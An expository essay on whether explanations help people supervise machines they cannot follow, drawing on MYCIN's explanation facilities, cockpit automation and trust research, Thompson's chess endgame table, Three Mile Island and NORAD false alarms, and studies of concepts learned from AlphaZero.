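# When Users Cannot Follow the Machine: Expert Systems, Autopilots and the Effect of Explanations

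## Expert systems, autopilots and the people who supervise them

Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have worried about people who work with machines whose reasoning they cannot follow. Builders of expert systems, programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to give advice on a case, feared that physicians and other professionals would reject advice if they could not see the reasons for it. Researchers studying aviation and industrial plants found that automatic equipment baffled skilled operators even when it worked exactly as designed. Both groups hoped that explanations, or at least better displays, would lead people to use the machines well. Designers now have the same hope for the written explanations that language models produce with their answers.

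### Rules, facts and an inference engine

A classic expert system has a set of if-then rules, a database of the facts known so far about the case, and an inference engine, which is a general program that matches the rules against the facts. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) describes the simplest engine as one that repeats a cycle. The engine finds the rules whose "if" part the facts satisfy, selects one by some criterion, and carries out its "then" part, which may add a new fact to the database. Then the cycle starts again.

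Michie's cycle runs forwards from the facts. Many advisory programs run backwards instead, from a goal to the facts that would settle it. Take an invented adviser for motorists with two rules:

- Rule 1: if the headlights do not come on, then the battery is flat.
- Rule 2: if the engine does not turn over and the battery is flat, then recommend charging the battery.

The program's goal is to determine whether to recommend charging the battery. It searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 2, which requires that the engine does not turn over and that the battery is flat. No rule determines whether the engine turns over, so the program prints that question, and the driver answers that it does not. A flat battery is the conclusion of Rule 1, so it becomes the new goal, and the program prints a question about the headlights. The driver tries them and they don't come on. The program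 then concludes from Rule 1 that the battery is flat, and from Rule 2 it recommends charging the battery.

A driver who reports engine trouble may think a question about the headlights is irrelevant. The program needs the answer to apply Rule 1, and it needs the conclusion of Rule 1 to apply Rule 2, so printing those two rules explains the question. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, had WHY and HOW commands that let a user move up and down a similar chain of rules. The driver's chain is short and uses terms every driver knows, but a chain drawn from hundreds of medical rules may be long and use terms the user does not know.

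Michie makes explanation part of his definition of an expert system. He writes that a program that makes good decisions but cannot explain them in terms a human expert can relate to may be a valuable product, but it belongs to another category, such as operations research or automatic control. He also reports that expert systems were slow to reach the market, and in 1984 he thought no more than ten were earning money. He blamed the difficulty of getting experts to put their knowledge into rules, and did not mention distrustful users. The small number of systems in use is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that people found them impossible to follow.

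### From autopilot to flight management system

Autopilots are older than computers, and by the 1930s aviators considered them essential for long-distance flying. An early autopilot did little more than hold the aircraft steady. Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, describes how airliners later gained computer-based navigation support, automatic throttles and automatic brakes, and how designers then joined these devices to the autopilot in a flight management system that could control an entire flight.

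Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how a pilot works with cockpit automation. The pilot uses a keyboard unit to enter a sequence of targets that define the intended path, then selects a mode, which determines what the automation controls and towards which target. The two most automatic modes, lateral navigation and vertical navigation, follow the whole path without further input. Near an airport, where an air traffic controller may order a change at short notice, the pilot can instead dial a single value into a panel and select a narrower mode. In "heading select", for example, the automation turns the aircraft to the dialled heading and holds it until the pilot changes the target or the mode.

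Modes also change without any command from the crew. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the automation levels it off and switches to another mode. It may also change mode when the pilot's input would put the aircraft into an unsafe condition. To know what the aircraft will do next, a pilot has to combine the labels that show the active modes, the targets on the panel, the route on the map display and some knowledge of what triggers a mode change.

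Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control because the operator acts on the aircraft or plant through a computer instead of directly. The supervisor plans, enters instructions, watches, diagnoses faults and steps in when necessary. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) uses a fuel calculation to show that watching involves more than looking at dials. An aircraft travelling at 200 miles an hour is 100 miles from its destination, so it has half an hour to fly. It burns 100 gallons an hour and therefore needs 50 gallons, but only 40 remain. Each reading may look normal by itself, and the pilot discovers the shortage only by reasoning from all of them. A supervisor of automation has to reason this way about the machine as well as the flight.

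### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system in control. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but one can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

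People also sometimes rely on a system they have little reason to trust. In 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was accelerating for take-off at Denver. At about 150 knots, as the nose was due to lift, the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before. They still stopped the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. The warning was false, though Wiener and Curry judge that the crew probably had little choice but to treat it as real. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the general point that people may have to rely on a system they do not highly trust, so a measure of trust cannot show whether they rely on it appropriately.

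Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two kinds of bad reliance their usual names. One is disuse, which means not using a helpful system. According to Wiener and Curry, many airline pilots did not let older autopilots track ground radio stations, even on coast-to-coast flights, because the wings rocked too much for the passengers' comfort. Nothing in their account suggests that the pilots were confused by what the autopilot was doing.

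Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a danger arises on one flight in 10,000, and the alarm always detects it but also sounds wrongly on one flight in 100. Over 10,000 flights, the alarm will sound correctly once and wrongly about 100 times. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 99 times in 100, but will also ignore the true alarm.

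Misuse is relying on a system when it is wrong. Lee and See cite the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Rudisill describes a crew that did both within moments while approaching San Diego in 1990. The automation was apparently taking the aircraft down too fast, and the ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots when they risk flying into terrain, sounded in time. The pilots heeded it, disconnected the automation and flew by hand. Wiener and Curry describe a 1978 accident in which the same kind of alarm went off three times during an approach that was far too fast. The captain continued, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the proper speed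 and overran the far end.

Experimenters have to score appropriate reliance case by case, because a simple rate of agreement will mislead them. If a program is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts everything it produces will also be right nine times in ten, without ever telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

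### How the worry arose

In medicine, the worry goes back to a 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, written by members of the MYCIN team, calls the essay a landmark. Gorry's group had written a program that advised on the diagnosis of acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method could not be the sole basis of a clinical assistant, since it works only after someone has reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice. He placed his hopes in the symbolic reasoning techniques of artificial intelligence and listed explanation among the main problems still to solve.

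He insisted that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to be able to explain the reasons for its actions in terms a physician can understand. It had to identify the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them, so that the expert could correct any that were wrong. It also had to let the user easily find out what it contained on a given subject.

Gorry was thinking mainly of experts who would repair the program. The MYCIN team thought physicians who would only take its advice needed explanations too, because explanations would encourage them to accept it. They recall that this seemed "immediately intuitive", and they did not test it until about ten years later, when they surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked high-quality explanation first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program. The survey is weaker evidence than physicians' actual use of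 such programs would be, because it records only what they say they require. The team also argued that users who understand how a system reached its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new ones. They added that physicians need to know why a recommendation is sound because they bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do.

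Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, doubted that more automation always made flying safer. Much of their 1980 memorandum consists of research questions, such as whether automatic equipment that changes a system's configuration should also tell the operator why. They also asked what makes an automatic system "interpretable", meaning that an operator can easily detect and diagnose its malfunctions. Gorry wanted the reasoning to be visible so that a physician could correct it, whereas Wiener and Curry wanted a pilot to be able to see that the machine had gone wrong. Their first design guideline is that the operator should easily understand how the system operates. In a later book on aviation automation, Billings listed opacity among its main problems, along with complexity, autonomy and the tight coupling of its parts.

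Wiener and Curry raised a concern opposite to that of the medical programmers, asking whether pilots would rely too much on alarm systems they could not check. The aviation industry was planning "smart" systems that would use extremely complicated logic to suppress obvious false alarms and rank the rest by urgency. Wiener and Curry offered no data on this question, but a person who cannot follow a machine may also have no grounds for doubting it. They quote an airline training manager who had watched good first officers grow inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on a highly automated airliner. The manager blamed automation itself and did not mention difficulty understanding it.

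### The argument in four premises

Put together, the fears and hopes of the two fields form a single argument.

1. **The machine reaches its output by steps the user cannot follow.** Such a machine is inscrutable to that user, even if it can print every step, because the steps fall outside what Michie called the human window, the range of memory use and calculation that a person can keep up with. Evidence against this premise would be rejected programs and surprised crews in cases where the users could restate the machine's reasoning in their own terms.

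2. **A user who cannot follow the machine distrusts it or withdraws from it.** Withdrawal may be disuse, or it may be disengagement, in which people remain responsible for the result but cease to question, monitor or intervene. The premise fails if people readily rely on machines they cannot follow, or if they leave machines unused for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding.

3. **Withdrawal wastes good advice and worsens failures.** It would count against this if the neglected advice was no better than the users' own judgement, or if closer attention from the operators would not have changed how the failures ended.

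4. **An explanation interface restores understanding and with it appropriate reliance.** An explanation interface is any part of a system that tells the user why it asked, concluded or did something, and the premise is in trouble if people who receive explanations accept wrong advice as often as people who do not.

The fourth premise contains two claims that an experiment can test separately, since a person may understand a system better and still be no better at telling when it is wrong. The premise also doesn't account for how much time the person has to read an explanation. A physician can read a chain of rules before writing a prescription, but the crew at Denver had a split second to decide whether the shaking column meant anything, and an explanation that took longer than that to read could not have helped them.

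## What makes a machine's reasoning inscrutable

A machine's reasoning is inscrutable to users who cannot follow it using concepts they already have. The same reasoning may be clear to other people. For example, a cockpit computer may confuse the pilot but not the engineer who programmed it.

Muggleton and Michie, in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, define intelligibility, the opposite of inscrutability. An interaction with a machine is intelligible to a user if the concept descriptions the machine uses in it stay logically equivalent to some of the user's own concepts, meaning that they pick out exactly the same cases. Suppose a bank's program sorts loan applicants into groups, and group 7 contains exactly those who are self-employed with no savings. A loan officer can then follow any reasoning that mentions group 7. If the group instead contains some of the self-employed,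 some pensioners and everyone with a 4 in their postcode, it matches none of the officer's concepts. The definition allows users to learn new concepts, so an officer who studied this group long enough might come to understand it.

Secrecy is a different problem from reasoning that is too complex to follow. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. The formula may be simple enough to work out by hand, and if so, publishing it would let a defendant follow the score and dispute it. Publishing it would not help readers who could not understand the steps.

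Being inscrutable is different from being unpredictable or wrong. Nobody can predict a roulette wheel, but it is easy to understand how it works, while a computer program may give the same baffling answer to the same question every time. A program that advises motorists might diagnose a flat battery whenever the headlights fail. The diagnosis will be wrong if the bulbs have blown, but a driver who reads the rule can see the mistake.

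Reasoning can be large without being inscrutable. A shop's annual accounts may cover 50,000 sales, but the owner can still follow them because the total breaks down into months and departments, and she can check any part she doubts. She would be unable to follow them only if the figures did not divide into anything she recognised.

### A table with no reasons in it

Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, take their main example from chess. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories came to a computing congress in Toronto with a program that played a single ending, king and queen against king and rook. With best play the side with the queen wins from all but a few special starting positions, and chess masters expected to win with the queen against any opponent.

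Thompson had made a computer work out the best move in each of about four million possible positions and store the results in a table, without giving the program any advice on how to play. The computer works backwards from positions in which the queen's side has already captured the rook or given checkmate. It marks as won every position from which the queen's side can reach one of these in a single move. Then it marks the positions in which every move open to the rook's side leads to a marked position. It repeats the two steps until it finds no new positions. To play, the program looks up the position on the board and makes the move stored with it.

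In Toronto the program took the rook and always made the move that delayed defeat longest. Thompson invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to win with the queen. They tried many times and failed, although they could have won from every position they faced. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending because the rook is thought to need the king's protection from the queen. The program repeatedly separated them, and the masters kept missing the best reply.

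Berliner and Day wanted to know the program's strategy, but the only explanation available from Thompson or the program was that the move was in the table. The table contains no goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so a full printout would have listed four million positions and moves without a reason for any of them. Playing the moves out would not have helped much either. From the hardest winning positions, the queen needs 31 moves of perfect play to win the rook or give mate, so the purpose of a move may become clear only much later in the game. Michie and Johnston compare the table to written words, which Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* only give the same answer again when questioned.

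The masters did not fail by chance. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a tournament in New Jersey, which it dates to the early 1980s, where top players called the ending easy and then failed repeatedly against Thompson's database.

However, these players were playing against the table, not using it. If Thompson had let Berliner and Day read the queen's moves from the table, they would have won every game without understanding them. The Toronto demonstration is good evidence that a machine can play well by a method experts cannot follow, but not that experts would refuse its advice.

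Some grandmasters also made progress in understanding the table. According to *Browne v Belle*, a chess.com post by DavidMMIX, Walter Browne played against it twice. He gave up the first game as a draw after 45 moves because he could not finish within the 50 moves that the rules allow, but he won the second in 1978. He spent the last 16 moves repeatedly putting the program in zugzwang, where a player must move and any move makes things worse. Zugzwang is an ordinary chess concept, and Browne applied it without an explanation from the machine. In the 1990s another grandmaster, John Nunn, analysed more than twenty of Thompson's endings in three books written for human players. Michie and Johnston had foreseen something similar in science. They imagine a chemist who resents getting unexplained answers from a giant table of facts and builds a new theory to account for them.

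### The human window

A program that uses a table like Thompson's looks up answers stored in advance, which takes a large memory but little calculation. A program can instead store almost nothing and calculate each answer when it is needed, by searching ahead through the possible moves and replies. Michie and Johnston place these methods at the two ends of a scale and argue that people cannot follow either.

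The look-ahead program fails its user in the opposite way from the table. It can explain a move in full by printing every line of play it examined. Suppose each player has 30 legal moves at each turn and the program looks four turns ahead, two for each side. It examines 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines of play. A person who read one line a second would need 225 hours, more than nine days without sleep, to read the record of a single move. The record would be a faithful explanation, meaning that it reports what produced the output, but it would be useless to the player. Thompson also built a program of this kind, the chess machine Belle, which examined several million positions for each move and, by Michie and Johnston's estimate, could beat 499 of every 500 chess players in the world.

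Michie and Johnston support their claim about readers with a table of estimates for the human brain, which they think could be off by about half. A person takes in about 30 bits of information a second, makes about 18 mental discriminations a second, holds about seven items in short-term memory, and needs two seconds to fetch an item from long-term memory. Chess masters cannot be searching millions of positions at that rate, so they must rely chiefly on recognising patterns and applying concepts to them.

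The human window is the narrow band between the two ends of the scale, where a person can follow both the memory and the calculation. A program's place on the scale does not determine how well it performs, since strong and weak programs exist at both ends. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) had already proposed intelligibility to the user as an aim for learning programs, in addition to making information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster to deliver.

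Michie and Johnston argue that as memory and processors get cheaper, designers who care only about efficiency will build programs near one end of the scale or the other, and users will not be able to follow them. That matters little while everything goes well, but when the machine does something strange, someone has to decide whether to step in. They imagine two supervisors of an automated factory or defence system that does the industrial equivalent of separating its king and rook. The move may be brilliant or it may be a malfunction, and the supervisors cannot find out which, because the system only repeats its answer. Michie and Johnston conclude that socially responsible designers must ensure that a system's decisions are "not only scrutable but refutable", so that supervisors can follow the reasons and show when they are bad.

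Michie and Johnston think that to meet this demand, a program has to hold its knowledge in familiar concepts from the start. Attaching an explanation interface to a finished program is not enough, because a trace of its steps is of little use if the steps are foreign to the user. They regard rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN as a beginning. They also suggest that factory robots should signal to each other in synthesised speech so that supervisors can overhear them. Society, they add, may one day refuse to certify an important system whose strategies nobody can understand.

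The weak point of this account is the window. The estimates for the brain show that people are slow, but Michie and Johnston do not use them to calculate where the window begins or ends, so nobody can tell whether a program falls inside it without trying the program on people. A rule can also be small in scale but unfamiliar. The bank's rule about pensioners and postcodes is short enough to memorise, but an officer who had memorised it would still have no idea what it was for.

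### Alarms and missile warnings

Outside chess, Michie and Johnston's example of too much information is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They write that the operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the plant stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in its early stages and that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. If 150 alarms arrive in five minutes, an operator has two seconds for each, which is the time Michie and Johnston allow for fetching a single item from long-term memory. The operators knew what each alarm meant but could not work out from all of them together that the valve was open.

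A light on the control panel also misled the operators. It showed that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. Automatic pumps had started to supply emergency cooling water, but the operators cut the flow because an instrument reading led them to think the system already held too much. Part of the reactor core melted. The flood of alarms explains only part of the failure, since the light would have been just as misleading with fewer alarms. The accident is also an awkward example of inscrutable reasoning, because the automatic pumps' response was simple and correct. The operators overrode it because they misunderstood the state of the reactor.

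Michie and Johnston offer only an imagined case for air defence. A warning system reports twenty Russian missiles on the way, and the officer in charge must be able to get an explanation from it before pushing the button. Actual false alarms had occurred not long before. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack after data from a test scenario got into the live warning system. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused warning displays to show missiles that did not exist. Each time, officers checked the satellite and radar reports directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert.

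False data had entered the system in 1979, and a component had corrupted the count in 1980, so the officers had no difficult chain of reasoning to follow. An explanation that went back only as far as the count on the screen would have repeated the mistake. The officers discovered the error by comparing the count with evidence that had reached them by another route. This supports the "refutable" half of Michie and Johnston's demand better than the "scrutable" half. The officers also needed a few minutes to make the comparison. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, a column in a computer trade paper, had the same reservation about Michie's proposal that advanced systems should explain their reasoning. He thought such systems would be an improvement, "assuming they are allowed time".

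### Whether transparency costs performance

Michie and Johnston discuss an objection they call "technomorphic", which holds that machines and brains have different strengths, so the best method for a machine will differ from the best method for a person. The world chess champion cannot search a million positions in his head, and a meteorologist cannot solve differential equations without a computer, but on this view programmers have no reason to copy these limitations.

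They accept that this is right if the only aim is to get the most out of the machine, but reply that the machine is part of a system that also contains people, who have to understand it. They agree that performance "must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency", and think this is acceptable because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

That reply works if the sacrifice is computer time, but cheaper computers do not make up for lost accuracy. Suppose an opaque diagnostic program is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and a transparent one is wrong in 10. The transparent program gives better results only if the physicians using it catch more than 5 of its 10 errors without overruling any of its correct diagnoses. If they also overrule 2 correct diagnoses, they have to catch more than 7 errors. Experiments would have to show whether people can do this, and Michie and Johnston report none.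 They do mention a program for diagnosing abdominal pain that doctors used, by their account, only under pressure from their superiors.

A second objection is that opacity often does no harm. Michie and Johnston largely agree. If a program schedules jobs better than a human project director could, the director may have no wish to look inside it, and they see no reason why he should. They require transparency only for tasks so difficult that a person and a machine must solve them together, or so important that lives or the economy depend on them. They say few such applications existed when they wrote. This restriction makes their claim more plausible and much narrower. It is also hard to reconcile with the book's suggestion, made without measurements, that complexity was largely to blame for the economic stagnation of the time.

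In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models often predict as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as a person's age or number of past offences. She rejected the assumption, shared by Michie and Johnston and their critics, that a transparent program has to perform worse. In one of her examples, which uses records of defendants in Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can apply the rules by hand, and anyone who thinks it unjust to count a defendant's age or sex can see exactly where the rules do so.

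Rudin also had a general reason to expect such results. For most such problems, many different models fit the data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. This argument is most convincing when the items in the data already represent things people understand. It is less convincing for chess positions, because the location of a single pawn means little without the rest of the board.

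### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Newer chess programs do not fit neatly on Michie and Johnston's scale. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a search through possible moves with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers the program adjusted during training. For each position, the network produces thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers, called activations. It does not list positions, as Thompson's table does, or print lines of play.

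Some of these numbers nevertheless correspond to things players have names for. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the trained network, although its training never rewarded it for playing like a person. So a machine may share some concepts with its users even when its designers did not try to keep it within the human window.

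The overlap may shrink in a network's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without explicit search. They tested whether its activations distinguished positions that experts had labelled with one of six concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By the fifteenth of the 18 layers, its accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65 per cent, while guessing would score about 50.

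Lomasov and colleagues then used positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, making memorised openings useless. Accuracy for their best method fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They conclude that stronger play goes with increasingly alien representations. Their tests show that six human concepts become harder to detect as the network approaches its choice of move, but cannot show whether a person could learn whatever replaces those concepts.

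In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with lines it rated lower. They then looked for a pattern that was stronger along the preferred line and involved as few activations as possible. Such a pattern might represent a reason for the plan, but it might also be an accident of one position or something every chess player knows, so they applied two filters.

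The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter kept a pattern only if activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activations from games between grandmasters. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters.

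The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They did not name or describe the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work out from the moves what the examples had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

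| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

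One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the black king slightly more exposed, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gain a lasting advantage. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six in total, and without the pawn's advance the sacrifice would have lost the game. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination of the two was unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues warn that their own description of the concept may not capture it fully.

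The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. No comparison group practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this less likely in players who search for unobvious ideas all the time. Even after studying AlphaZero's moves, the four players got more than half of the new puzzles wrong.

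Still, the result counts against Michie and Johnston's premise that people's mental structures cannot be changed, from which they concluded that designers must change the machines instead. The grandmasters seem to have changed theirs, as Browne had when he learned to beat Thompson's table, and as Muggleton and Michie's definition permits. But the grandmasters were among the strongest players alive, and they had time to analyse each position in depth with the correct moves in front of them, while the operators at Three Mile Island had seconds for each alarm and nobody to show them the right answer.

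## What a program can answer when it is asked why

Thompson's chess table could not answer questions about its strategy because it contained none. MYCIN, like the motorists' adviser, worked backwards through if-then rules, so it could cite the rule and the goal that led it to ask a question.

### From RULE to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN for his doctorate, added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was trying to apply. The rule appeared in LISP, a programming language few physicians could read, so the team wrote a translator. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a translated rule was still the only explanation MYCIN offered when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

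*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the translator worked. Rule authors built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had an English template with blanks. The templates could therefore translate any rule, including one an expert had just added.

Showing a user a single rule explains a question only if the user knows why the program is trying that rule. Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, replaced RULE with WHY and made the program keep a "history tree". For each goal, the tree records whether the program asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. If applying a rule raises a new goal, the program attaches that goal beneath the rule. WHY moves up the tree from the current question to the goal it serves, and the user can repeat the command to reach the top. HOW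 moves down from a goal to the rules or answers that settled it, or to rules the program has yet to try.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation about a patient called J. Smith, who has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Only circumstantial evidence is available about which bacterium is responsible. MYCIN's 23rd question is whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times, and each time MYCIN prints a rule one step further up the chain:

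- Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, then it is definite (1.0) that Smith is not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, then it is definite (1.0) that Smith has not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial and Smith is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and one other bacterium.

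MYCIN also separates the conditions it has established from those still open. The printout of Rule 543 lists the first three conditions as established, so the physician can see that the rule now depends only on the condition about steroids.

The numbers are certainty factors, which measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly a rule supports its conclusion when its conditions are definitely true. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so two rules at 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. A certainty factor is not a probability, and Clancey points out that rule authors also raised it for diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. The 0.4 for *E. coli* may therefore reflect both how likely the bacterium is and how dangerous it is to leave untreated, and nobody can separate the two by reading the rule.

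The physician says in answer to question 23 that Smith is not a compromised host. MYCIN concludes from Rule 343 that Smith is not immunosuppressed and from Rule 395 that Smith has not received steroids, so Rule 543 fails. The physician can then ask how MYCIN reached the conclusion about steroids, and it cites Rule 395 and question 23. MYCIN never asked about steroids, so this explanation could reveal the mistake to a physician who had forgotten Smith's steroid tablets when answering that question.

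Users could type such questions in ordinary English once the consultation was over. MYCIN looked up the words in a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and compared the sentence with about 50 patterns, without analysing the grammar in any depth. This was enough for it to explain why it had not done some things. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it replied that only Rule 33 could have led it to identify the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was rod-shaped.

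### Trace, justification and strategy

The answers about J. Smith are a trace, an account of the steps the program took. A physician who has read the trace may still have two questions about Rule 543.

MYCIN cannot explain why steroids should point to *E. coli*. That would require a justification, the medical reason that makes the step sound. Clancey explains that steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body, including *E. coli*. MYCIN contains none of this. Its rule goes straight from steroids to the bacteria, and no entry in the knowledge base even records that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

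The physician may also wonder why the program is considering steroids now. The answer is a strategy, the plan that orders the steps. A doctor might first consider the usual causes of bacterial meningitis and then look for anything that has weakened the patient's defences, since weakened patients catch unusual infections.

The order in which MYCIN took up questions came partly from the people who wrote the rules. Whoever wrote Rule 543 put "meningitis" before "bacterial" so that the program would settle the general question before the specific one, but the rule does not record that reason. The rest of the order was accidental, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. If a physician asked why MYCIN considered alcohol before steroids, the true answer would be that Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, has a lower number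 than Rule 543.

A reader can also misunderstand a printed rule because its conditions look alike but have different purposes. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The alcoholism is evidence about the infection, while the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks.

Clancey's best-known example of a missing justification is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this simple rule was so difficult to understand. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this can break the rule when the child might otherwise die of an infection. Someone who has read only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would discolour the child's teeth or poison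 the child. A user may therefore need the justification more than the trace to override a program when it is wrong.

When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors often could not, or they answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey inferred that experienced doctors no longer go through the underlying reasons in ordinary cases. MYCIN's rules left out these reasons because the experts' everyday thinking did. Students need them, however, and Clancey discovered the gap when he built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little its explanations could help students.

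A justification also has no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads to the chemistry of bone, and from there to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks people stop asking when an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as that black teeth are undesirable. But an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid. By 1993 Clancey regarded the justifications of MYCIN's rules as "post-hoc design rationales", which help a later reader see why someone wrote a rule but do not prove that it is correct.

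### Questions that MYCIN answered badly

The MYCIN team collected examples of inadequate answers in a seminar series in 1979 and 1980. Many came from what the team called missing support knowledge, the justification that Clancey found lacking. Others arose because the program did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to spell out every question in full, even when it followed directly from the one before. The program also misinterpreted what users wanted to know. The team found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

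*Explanation* (Davis, 1980) describes TEIRESIAS, the program Davis wrote to explain and correct MYCIN's reasoning. A user who types WHY may want to know why the program asked this question instead of another, or why it asked it now. TEIRESIAS always interpreted WHY as "which goal does this question serve?" and printed that interpretation, so users could at least see when this was not what they meant. In one example, the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY produces a rule in which a hospital infection is weak evidence (0.2) for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. A novice would naturally ask why a hospital infection is evidence for *Pseudomonas*. The reason is that such bacteria are common in hospitals, but the system does not represent that fact. Davis accepts that a program has to stop answering such questions at some point, but thinks it should be able to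 answer at least the first.

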